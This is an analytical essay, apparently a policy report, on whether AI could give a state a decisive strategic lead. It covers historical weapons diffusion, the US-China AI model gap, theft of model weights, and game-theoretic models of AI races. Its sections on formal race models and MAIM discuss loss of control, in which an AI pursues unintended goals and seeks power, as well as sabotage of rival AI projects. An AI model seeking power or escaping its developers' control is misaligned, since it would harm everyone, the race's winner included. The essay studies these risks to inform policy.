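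Cheaper power would also lead people to use more of it. Suppose, very generously, that the whole price of electricity, including the grid, fell by 90%, and that use rose in inverse proportion to the price until it was ten times higher. The benefit would be about 1.7% × ln(10), or 4% of output, which an economy growing at 3% a year gains in about 16 months. In China, which has more heavy industry, electricity probably accounts for around 4% of output, and the same calculation gives about 9%. Entirely new industries could add to these figures, but the gain would have to be many times larger to produce anything like a tenfold lead.

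Abundant electricity does little by itself to help a state dominate its rivals. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, which has helped its factories but has not let it dominate any nuclear-armed state.

The gains would also come slowly. A 400-megawatt plant that ran 90% of the time would produce about 3.2 terawatt-hours a year, and the United States generates more than 4,000. Replacing all of that would take roughly 1,300 plants, and opening one every week would take 25 years. Rivals could watch the construction and start building their own. Patents would not stop them for long. A patent has to describe how the invention works and normally lasts 20 years, and a hostile government can ignore it. Magnets, materials and manufacturing skill would be harder to copy, but SPARC and BEST already use the same basic design, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets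 hold the hot fuel.

Fusion could matter more as a source of power for AI. Suppose a one-gigawatt data centre costs $40 billion and lasts five years, or $8 billion a year. At $60 a megawatt-hour, its electricity would add about $0.5 billion a year, so free electricity would cut the total cost by only about 6%. A country with plenty of chips but too little power to run them would benefit more, although fusion would have to compete with gas, solar and fission plants, which companies can already build.

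Fusion could also make countries less dependent on imported fuel. China buys most of its oil from abroad, and much of it arrives by sea, where the US Navy could stop it in a war. Fusion would reduce that danger only as cars, lorries and industry switched to electricity, and aircraft and most ships would still need fuel. A country that no longer feared a blockade would have one less reason to strike early, as Japan did in 1941 after an American embargo cut off most of its oil. But its rivals would lose a way to put pressure on it without attacking its territory.

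## How long would a technological lead last?

A technological lead is decisive only if the leader can turn it into deployed force before rivals copy or counter it. Suppose a country invents a weapon eight months before its rival, and each then needs three years to build a usable force. Once the leader's force is ready, it has eight months before the rival's is ready too. If the rival can build its own in two years, it is ready four months before the leader. If it can build a countermeasure within a year, the weapon is out of date before either side has deployed it.

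The American atomic monopoly lasted four years and still failed this test, because the United States built so few bombs in that time.

### How quickly did rivals catch up in the past?

The table compares first tests for the two bombs and the long-range missile, and first deployment for multiple warheads and stealth aircraft.

| | First state | Main rival | Interval | How much espionage helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
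| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years | A lot: spies supplied the design |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 3 years | Probably little |
| Intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 15 months | Little: the American programme was well under way |
| Multiple warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1974–75 | 4–5 years | No large role is known |
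| Stealth aircraft | United States, 1983 | China, 2017 | 34 years | Some: hackers stole data on American aircraft |

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. The historian David Holloway estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The Soviets still had to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium, and that work largely determined the date of their first test. Fuchs also passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, but he left Los Alamos five years before the Americans found a design that worked.

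Stealth took much longer to copy, although the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published the basic theory in 1962. American engineers used a translation of his work to design their first stealth aircraft. The hard part was making the shapes, coatings and engines. Countering stealth took less time than copying it. In 1999 a Serbian unit shot down an American stealth aircraft with a missile system designed around 1960.

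In most of these cases, a lack of factories and engineering experience held rivals back more than secrecy did. AI might be easier to copy, because a trained model is a computer file. A rival that stole one would have the finished product, whereas Fuchs could hand over only a blueprint. But AI might also help the leader invent the next version, which a bomb could not do.

### Could AI research done by AI widen a small lead?

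If AI systems could design better AI systems, a laboratory that was slightly ahead might pull away from the others. Rendall and colleagues describe three ways this could happen: AI could improve its own algorithms, design better chips, and help factories make more of them. They cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

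If a laboratory's research becomes four times as fast once its AI reaches a certain level, a laboratory with an eight-month lead would make as much progress in the eight months before its rival reaches that level as it would have made in 32 months at the old pace. The rival then speeds up too and remains eight months behind. But those eight months now contain four times as much progress, so the same lead could be much more useful in a war.

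A milder version of this may already be happening. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the research group METR finds that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete alone now doubles about every four months, when it used to double every seven. At the new rate, a model eight months ahead of its rival can handle tasks four times as long, compared with a little over twice as long at the old rate.

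AI companies already use their models for much of their own research. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarises a risk report that the company published in August, according to which Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems. Research was significantly faster as a result, but not yet twice as fast.

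If Claude writes most of the code but research is still less than twice as fast, other work must be limiting the speed of research, as it would in an economy that AI had only partly automated. For example, if coding takes 40% of researchers' time and AI makes it instant, research goes only about 1.7 times as fast.

Computing power is probably the tightest remaining limit. Laboratories test ideas by training models, and if a training run takes three months on all the available chips, a cleverer researcher can't finish it sooner. Even in Anthropic's most extreme scenario, in which AI improves itself without human help, computing power limits the pace, according to The Decoder.

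Better judgement can partly make up for a shortage of chips, since a researcher who picks the right experiments can run fewer. Anthropic tested Claude's judgement by comparing its choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. That improvement may matter more for the pace of research than the amount of code Claude writes.

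A new chip plant takes years to build, and Rendall and colleagues note the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. AI could therefore widen a lead in software within months, though a software lead is also the easiest to steal. A lead in chips or weapons would take years to grow.

### How far behind is China?

From 2023 to the end of 2025, the best Chinese AI models were on average seven months behind the best American ones, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into one index. The gap varied between four and 14 months.

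Other testers have made similar comparisons, including the US government's centre for testing AI, CAISI (2026), and the private company Artificial Analysis (2026). The table shows which earlier American model each Chinese model roughly matched. The rows on GLM-5.2 come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Chinese model | American model it matched | Gap between releases | Tester |
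|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | GPT-5 | 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 2 months | DeepSeek itself |
| GLM-5.2, June | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June, hacking only | Opus 4.6 | 4 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3, July | GPT-5.5 | 3 months | Artificial Analysis |

CAISI's figure for DeepSeek is more reliable than the company's own because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some private ones, which developers could not train their models for.

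Kimi K3 led some analysts to conclude that China had caught up with the United States in AI. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute called "China has caught up in frontier AI". That conclusion fits the general rankings but not the harder tests of hacking, which matter more for a first strike. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model in a simulated attack on a company network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tasks that required turning a known software flaw into an attack, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in about 20.

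Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspects that Kimi K3's maker tuned it to do well on popular tests. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, but the hacking results support his suspicion. Even so, he reports a British government finding that the gap in hacking is closing. The best downloadable models, which are Chinese, were four to seven months behind in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

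News reports often give the gap between US and Chinese AI models as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a gap of 6% in June, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, reported about 3% in October. Such percentages can make the gap look trivial, because both countries' models get nearly full marks on the easier tests. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% in a mathematics contest and GPT-5.5 scored 99%, but on rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5 had about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task, so it would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek had an even chance of solving.

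The gap also changes with each release. On a newer version of its index, Artificial Analysis gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 53 points and Kimi K3 44. American companies differ widely among themselves. In a coding test listed in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 16.7%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 16.1%. A government benefits from one company's lead only if that company cooperates.

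All these comparisons depend on models that outsiders can test. A contributor to the forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* points out that a race to self-improving AI depends instead on the best model inside each laboratory. CAISI tested one model that Anthropic had not offered to the general public, Mythos Preview. It scored 57% at building attacks from known flaws, compared with 41% for the best publicly available American model and 21% for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Counting Mythos Preview nearly doubled the American lead on that test, although GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on another test of hacking.

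A reasonable estimate is that public Chinese models in 2026 lag American ones by three to eight months, and by longer on the hardest tasks. The real gap is larger if American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do. The gap between the best unreleased models is unknown, and Chinese planners also have to guess at it.

### Copying, theft and chips

The cheapest way to follow a leader in AI is distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. The follower needs only enough access to the leader's product to collect them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. American companies block many requests for help with cyberattacks, so a follower may have fewer good answers to train on.

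Outsiders can't distill a model they can't use. American companies could therefore lengthen their lead by keeping their best models to themselves, but they would lose sales that help pay for chips and research. A rival might then put more effort into stealing the models.

Such a thief would target the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fit on a single large hard drive. A successful thief would catch up with the leader in a day, and one who succeeded every year would never be more than a year behind. Rendall and colleagues cite writers who think, for this reason, that espionage would make any AI advantage short-lived.

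However, a stolen model still needs chips to run on. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy notes that China might be unable to compete even with the same models as the United States, because it has less computing power. The United States had about five times as much as China in the May 2025 figures given earlier, so it could run about five copies of the same model for each Chinese one. If those copies were doing AI research, the American lead would probably start to grow again soon after the theft.

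The United States has tried to preserve its advantage in AI by restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The gap between the two countries' public models nevertheless narrowed in the first half of 2026, although supporters of the controls had expected it to widen. American private investment in AI was 23 times China's, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), but Chinese companies have learned to do more with fewer chips. The controls may still have slowed them, since nobody knows how good their models would be with unlimited chips.

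Chip controls would matter most if AI took over the research, because chips would then do the work that a laboratory's scientists do now. Washington was still debating whether and how far to restrict China's access to chips as Xi Jinping prepared for a September visit, according to CNAS's *Sharper* (2026).

### Invention and adoption

A technological lead helps an army only if the army can use the technology. In his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that a new technology favours the states that can afford it and reorganise around it, which are often not the states that invented it. Britain had the first true aircraft carrier in 1918, but the United States and Japan made better use of carriers in the Second World War. Britain also invented the tank, but Germany defeated the British and French armies in France in 1940 despite having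 fewer tanks. It won partly because it concentrated its tanks in fast-moving divisions and gave them radios and air support.

The atomic bomb is an important exception. The United States used it three weeks after the first test, because the country already had long-range bombers and had spent months training crews. The bomb required money and scientists more than a new kind of military organisation.

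China has put more emphasis on adopting AI than the United States has. Kyle Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to use AI throughout manufacturing, science and public services. China's military has also long sought to use AI for attack and defence. JPMorganChase similarly contrasts an American bet on the best models with a Chinese bet on using good ones widely. The Next Web reports that China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, which would help it if the contest came to depend on making drones or missiles.

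Fast progress in AI strengthens Horowitz's argument in one way. Armed forces usually take years to adopt a major new system, so adopting one a year faster than a rival matters more than an eight-month lead in the laboratory. And while an army is testing one AI system, laboratories may produce several better ones, so the army that can replace its systems fastest will have the best ones in service.

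The argument is weaker for software that requires little reorganisation. An existing cyber unit could start using a better hacking model within days. AI could also help with adoption, for example by connecting new software to old equipment or running thousands of simulated exercises. It could do less to persuade commanders to trust a system untested in war.

An eight-month lead might therefore be long enough for a surprise cyberattack. It would be too short to disarm a nuclear rival, even if Pimpale is right that a state well ahead in AI could build the means to do so in two to five years.

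## What do formal models of an AI race show?

A lead of a few months may tempt both sides to hurry, the leader to keep its lead and the other side to close the gap. Either can move faster by spending less time on safety. The worst possible result is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and nobody can stop it. Unlike defeat in a war, this would hurt the winner of the race as badly as the loser.

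*The Manhattan Trap* gives several reasons why racing makes loss of control more likely. Developers don't yet know how to specify an advanced system's goals reliably, and a capable system might seek power as a means to almost any goal. A race takes money and people away from solving these problems. AI would also give a state a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely fast, and developers would then have the least time to check that their old methods of control still worked.

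Game theorists use simple models to study the choice between speed and safety. They specify the players, what each can do and how much each values the possible results (its payoffs), and then look for an equilibrium, a combination of choices that no player would want to change alone. The models can show what a government would have to believe for racing to make sense. They can't predict whether there will be an AI race, because nobody has measured its payoffs.

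### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

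A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success seems as bad to it as a disaster. When µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams.

| What the teams know | µ = 2, *e* = 1 | µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 |
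|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 42% |

Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. When every team's capability is public, closely matched teams can see that cutting a few corners would decide the race, so each keeps reducing safety to get ahead of the other. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks. This can be more dangerous than making all capabilities public if enmity is low, as in the last column.

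More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With µ = 2 and *e* = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk under complete ignorance from 0% to 60%.

The danger of openness depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to the model. Their parameter *m*, which they call decisiveness, measures how reliably a lead turns into victory. A lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning when *m* is 6 and more than 99% when *m* is 50.

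In their main example, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when *m* is above about 6. In less decisive races, openness is safer because a small lead isn't worth much risk and a state that learns it is far behind competes less. They also found that danger increases if the loser can cause a disaster too, for example by testing its own risky system, because each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

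Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to show how a race can become more decisive. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed and American spending was rising fast. The example fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which could by itself explain the rise in spending.

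### Is a close race more dangerous?

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that repeatedly decide whether to deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. Each state's knowledge grows by chance through three levels. At the top level, the technology is completely safe. Below that level, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands better. The winner's payoff is 0 and the loser's is −*e*, but if there is a disaster, both states receive −1.

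A simplified version shows when a state that is behind will gamble. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 30% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise it loses. Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −*e*, and a disaster is worth −1. The state should deploy if *e* is above 0.25. If its technology is so poor that it has only a 5% chance of winning, and the risk of disaster is still 10%, *e* must be above 0.67.

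In these models, the most dangerous laggard is one that hates losing and still has a fair chance of winning. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a system it understands better, so a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. When enmity is low or the laggard is far behind, a clear lead can be safer, because the laggard holds back until it catches up. Public Chinese models are three to eight months behind American ones, so China looks more like a laggard with a fair chance of winning than one that is far behind.

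Safety research can also make disaster more likely in this model. In one example with low enmity, states avoid using the technology at full strength if each attempt carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster, but use it at full strength at every stage if the chance is below about 17%. An advance that cut the chance per attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall risk of disaster. Once states are willing to use the technology anyway, further safety improvements reduce the risk.

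This result depends on states having something to gain by waiting. Lower enmity, by contrast, never makes the race more dangerous in the model.

### RAND's two-country game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each make a single choice, at the same time, between baseline development and accelerated development, which puts less effort into reducing risk. In the model, one of them is certain to develop AGI first.

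- The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B.
- If both choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*.
- If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for loss of control, misuse and war.

Let A be 100, B be 20, *x* be 25% and *c* be 10. If both countries choose baseline development, each can expect the average of 100 and 20, which is 60. If one accelerates alone, it can expect 75% of 100 plus 25% of 20, minus 10, which is 70. The slower country can expect 25% of 100 plus 75% of 20, which is 40. If both accelerate, the odds are even again but both subtract 10, so each can expect 50. In the table, the first number in each pair is Country 1's payoff.

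| *c* = 10 | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| Country 1: accelerated | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries accelerate and end up with 50 when they could have had 60.

Now raise the cost of haste to 30.

| *c* = 30 | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
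| Country 1: accelerated | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

If Country 2 shows restraint, Country 1 now does better by showing restraint too, because accelerating would reduce its payoff from 60 to 50. But if Country 2 accelerates, Country 1 should still accelerate, because 30 is better than 10. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) > *c*

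The left side is what a country gains by improving its odds of being first. In both tables it is 20.

The same numbers can be used to calculate how much a country must trust its rival for restraint to make sense. It should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival holding back exceeds the gain from haste divided by *c*. That threshold is two-thirds when *c* is 30 and one-fifth when *c* is 100. A greater shared danger therefore makes restraint reasonable even between countries that trust each other little.

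Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose every round until AGI arrives. In one version, both hold back until either accelerates, and then both accelerate from then on. This can make restraint stable even when *c* is 10. If we ignore what the countries earn from ordinary AI in the meantime and assume AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, a country that cheats for a year has an expected gain of 2, because it gains 20 only if AGI arrives that year. But it also starts a race in which it will eventually lose 10.

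On these numbers, a country benefits from cheating only if it can hide it for about seven years. If AGI has a 40% chance of arriving each year, two years are enough. Restraint therefore becomes harder as AGI gets closer, and the countries need to detect cheating faster.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, the same kind of game as Rousseau's stag hunt and the RAND game with a high *c*. In its example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. The payoffs are only illustrative, and they give even the winner of a race far less than it would get if both states held back.

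Supporters of racing believe that superintelligence can defeat any army. If they are right, a developer that lost control of it would be defenceless. Winning the race might also require surviving an attack by a frightened rival, and could give a few people enough power to overthrow their own government.

This is a strong reply to someone who thinks AI will become overwhelmingly powerful and hard to control, but a weaker one to someone who expects powerful AI to be obedient. Greater power alone doesn't settle the matter, because it raises both the value of winning and the harm from an accident. Doubling both sides of RAND's inequality doesn't change the result.

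*The Manhattan Trap* itself describes a case in which racing would be rational. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as losing control, it will build superintelligence. It would hold back if it put the chance of China building one below 10%, so reliable information about China could change its decision even if the technology were no safer.

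*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, reaches more pessimistic conclusions. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would give the United States and China the fastest economic growth, but the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Wonder weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike all make the rivalry worse. Cooperation may become possible once Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, including misuse and AI with the wrong goals. The two RAND studies differ on whether repeated play helps, but in both a shared danger can make cooperation possible.

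### Does a bigger disaster deter anyone?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a model first circulated in December 2025, concludes that a shared danger will not stop a race that has already begun. (Preemption here means deploying AGI before a rival does, rather than attacking.) The state that deploys first pays a cost I. Its AGI is safe with probability π and is then worth V, of which the other state gets a share S. If the AGI is unsafe, both suffer damage D. Their expected payoffs are:

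- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. When a state compares leading with following, it cancels out.

Suppose V is 100, I is 10, π is 80%, S is 0 and D is 400. The leader expects a benefit of 80, damage of 80 and a cost of 10, for a total of −10. The follower expects −80. Each state therefore expects to lose by deploying, but to lose more if its rival deploys first. If D rises to 4,000, the payoffs fall to −730 and −800, but leading is still better by 70. Tan calls the conditions in which states deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and shows that it expands as D increases.

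In Tan's model, a state can't avoid disaster by holding back, because its rival will deploy anyway. This differs from nuclear deterrence, where a state that doesn't attack can expect to avoid disaster.

This result depends entirely on the assumption that the rival is certain to deploy. If the rival might hold back instead, and both states get 0 when neither deploys, a state should deploy only if it thinks its rival is more than 12.5% likely to do so when D is 400, or more than 91% likely when D is 4,000. A larger disaster therefore deters a state unless it is certain that its rival will deploy. Tan says that RAND's game describes the choice before a race begins, while this one describes a race already under way. But states can be unsure of each other's plans even during a race, so the model fits best at the end, when both sides think deployment is unstoppable.

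The result also depends on the loser getting nothing. If the follower's share were 40%, the leader would expect −42 and the follower −48, and the advantage of going first would shrink from 70 to 6.

A state that believes it is more careful than its rival has an extra reason to hurry, and both rivals can believe this even though at least one must be wrong. If a state thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and the rival's only 70%, its expected loss from letting the rival go first is 120 instead of 80. The difference grows with D, the harm from a disaster, so the people most afraid of a disaster may be the most eager to go first. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by the heads of several AI companies.

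### When would a pause serve both states?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when it would be in each state's own interest to join a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is a loss of C for each state. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a win by a racing state carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, while a win by a pausing state carries none.

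The 15% is based on surveys of AI researchers. Among more than 2,700 respondents, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters such as a permanent loss of human control. Their answers show widespread concern, but they don't establish how much of the danger comes from racing.

For two equally capable states, the formulas give the values of C above which a pause makes sense. The number σ measures technological uncertainty, and a higher σ makes the winner harder to predict.

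| | If the rival also pauses | Even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all (W = 1), σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller prize (W = 0.7), σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, where a safe defeat is worth 0, both states race if C is below 1.6. If C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, they face a trust dilemma. A smaller prize or a less predictable race makes a pause easier to sustain.

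Getting both states to pause is harder when they are unequal. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of winning if both follow the same policy, σ is 0.1 and the winner takes all. If C is 2, the leader will pause even if the laggard races, because it will probably win anyway and doesn't want to risk a catastrophe. The laggard will race, because it sees little hope of winning otherwise. It would join the pause only if C were above about 3.7.

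The model may make a pause look more attractive than it is. In the model, even if both states pause, one of them eventually gets a perfectly safe superintelligence. In reality, a long moratorium would delay the benefits and might end before anyone had learned to control the technology.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly. They cite the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. This is good evidence of public and official concern, but it doesn't show that any government thinks a catastrophe would be bad enough to justify giving up a chance of winning.

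### The inputs that decide the result

The models differ mainly in their assumptions about how much winning is worth, how likely loss of control is, and whether the loser survives. RAND's formula can show the effect of each. Suppose losing control would do 200 units of damage, so the expected damage from haste is 200 times the extra chance of losing control. As before, *x* is 25%.

| Winner gets | Loser gets | Extra chance of losing control | Gain from haste | Cost of haste | Is restraint stable? |
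|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 5% | 20 | 10 | No |
| 50 | 20 | 5% | 7.5 | 10 | Yes |
| 100 | 70 | 5% | 7.5 | 10 | Yes |
| 100 | 20 | 15% | 20 | 30 | Yes |
| 100 | −200 | 15% | 75 | 30 | No |

In the last row, losing the race is as bad as losing control. Restraint would then be stable only if haste raised the chance of losing control by more than 37.5 percentage points. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar situation when enmity is at its maximum, and Tan assumes that the loser is completely dominated. RAND's own game assumes instead that the loser gets something positive.

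It therefore matters whether nuclear deterrence would survive, even if nobody plans to attack. A country that expects to keep its ability to retaliate can lose the race and remain independent, which puts it closer to the third row. A country that expects its rival to disarm it is closer to the last row, and may race even if it thinks racing is very dangerous.

### What the models leave out

None of these models includes both governments and the companies that build AI for them. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments decide how fast their countries develop AI. But a company weighs its profits against its own share of the damage. If it received a tenth of the national gain from haste and bore a hundredth of the cost, it would gain 2 and lose 0.3 even when *c* is 30. So even if both governments preferred restraint, they might still have to stop their own companies from racing.

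Giving each country a single payoff also leaves out disagreements within it. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president faces a four-year election cycle, which can favour policies that harm the country in the long run. The people who would control a superintelligence might also gain enormously from a victory that left most of their fellow citizens less free.

A real race may not have a clear finish either. In Abraham and colleagues' game, AGI arrives as a single event, and only one country develops it, but the loser might build its own system a few months later, perhaps with even less care. Haste might also fail to help, because a small accident could cause a public backlash that slows down the country that hurried, and a follower could save time by learning from the leader's mistakes.

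Mistaken beliefs are the hardest thing to model. In the models by Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al., states can be unsure how capable they or their rivals are, but they still know the correct range of possibilities, unlike American forecasters during the missile gap.

States may also disagree about the danger. Suppose that, in RAND's game, the United States puts the danger of haste at 30 and China puts it at 10. China will accelerate no matter what the United States does, so the United States should accelerate too, even though it thinks both countries would be better off if both held back. Both can also end up accelerating when they agree that the danger is 30. If the United States thinks China is less than two-thirds likely to hold back, it will accelerate, and China will have to do the same.

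## Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI?

A state losing an AI race could try to sabotage the leader, as in Root's model. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that sabotage would be the normal response to any bid for AI dominance. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

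### The case for MAIM

The argument is that a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has a reason to stop the project, even if it trusts the rival's intentions. If the rival succeeds, it may be able to dictate to every other country. If the rival loses control of its AI, the result may be just as bad for them.

Stopping a rival's AI also looks feasible. The most advanced AI needs huge data centres, which are hard to hide and depend on steady power. A state could begin by secretly sabotaging training runs and, if that failed, damage the data centres. If every government expected this, none would try to race far ahead, and rivals would develop AI slowly and at roughly the same pace.

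Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM relies on the threat of a preventive attack, against a rival that has done nothing except build computers.

Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy lists the ways China might respond to an American AI project, rising in severity from cyberattacks and untraceable sabotage, through assassinations of researchers and missile strikes on data centres, to nuclear weapons. He thinks the most severe are far less likely than the mildest. He uses China as the attacker for simplicity, but points out that Russia may have a stronger motive, because it can't hope to compete in AI.

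### How likely is MAIM to work?

Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is, assuming that the ones before it are true.

| Claim | Estimate | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China will expect to be left almost powerless if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | A small lead could grow quickly once AI does the research | China would still have nuclear weapons |
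| China will then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage | 60% | China won't trust a dominant United States to respect its sovereignty | China will fear retaliation, and may expect to catch up anyway |
| The United States will then back down | 60% | Americans want to avoid nuclear war more than they want dominance | American leaders may think China is bluffing |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, his estimate of the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. The same numbers imply a 42% chance that China carries out a damaging sabotage campaign, and a 17% chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down, which is the outcome most likely to lead to war.

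These estimates are one researcher's judgements. Lowering each by ten percentage points would put the chance of MAIM working at 15%, and raising each by ten would put it at 39%. The claims also affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard.

Delaney counts China as "almost powerless" if the Communist Party has lost power or China is no longer a great power. A lead of a week would not be enough to cause either. AI would also have to take months or years to go from human level to superintelligence for China to see a danger it could still prevent. If it took days, China would have no time to react, and if it took decades, the United States might never get far enough ahead.

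Even then, China might misjudge what it saw. Spies can report how well an American model performs, but not how a superintelligence would change the balance of power. Delaney observes that influential people in China are more likely than Americans to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If these doubters are wrong, China might be working on other designs when the United States builds a superintelligence.

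The estimate that China will cause a six-month delay looks high if China uses only cyberattacks. Holding back a whole industry for half a year would take much more than the Chinese-linked campaigns of 2026 achieved, and more violent methods would carry much more risk. Raids on nuclear sites have had to cause delays of years to be worthwhile, but six months could matter a lot to China because it might remove most or all of the American lead in public models.

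China also has to consider whether the United States would use a decisive advantage. Delaney distinguishes between being able to defeat a rival and being able to do so with few losses. The United States might prefer to trade with China, or might hesitate because a few Chinese warheads could still reach American cities. Chinese leaders would take a large risk by relying on American restraint, because they could not enforce it.

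The American government might find it easier to back down if it could present a slowdown as its own decision about safety. China would probably have to slow its own AI too. Delaney thinks the United States would be likely to escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own.

### Red lines and hidden progress

AI improves gradually, without a clear event like a missile launch. The United States could keep adding chips and running larger training jobs without ever taking a step big enough to provoke an attack. Self-improving AI is an obvious place to draw a line, but companies already use AI for part of their research, so nobody can say exactly when a project crosses it.

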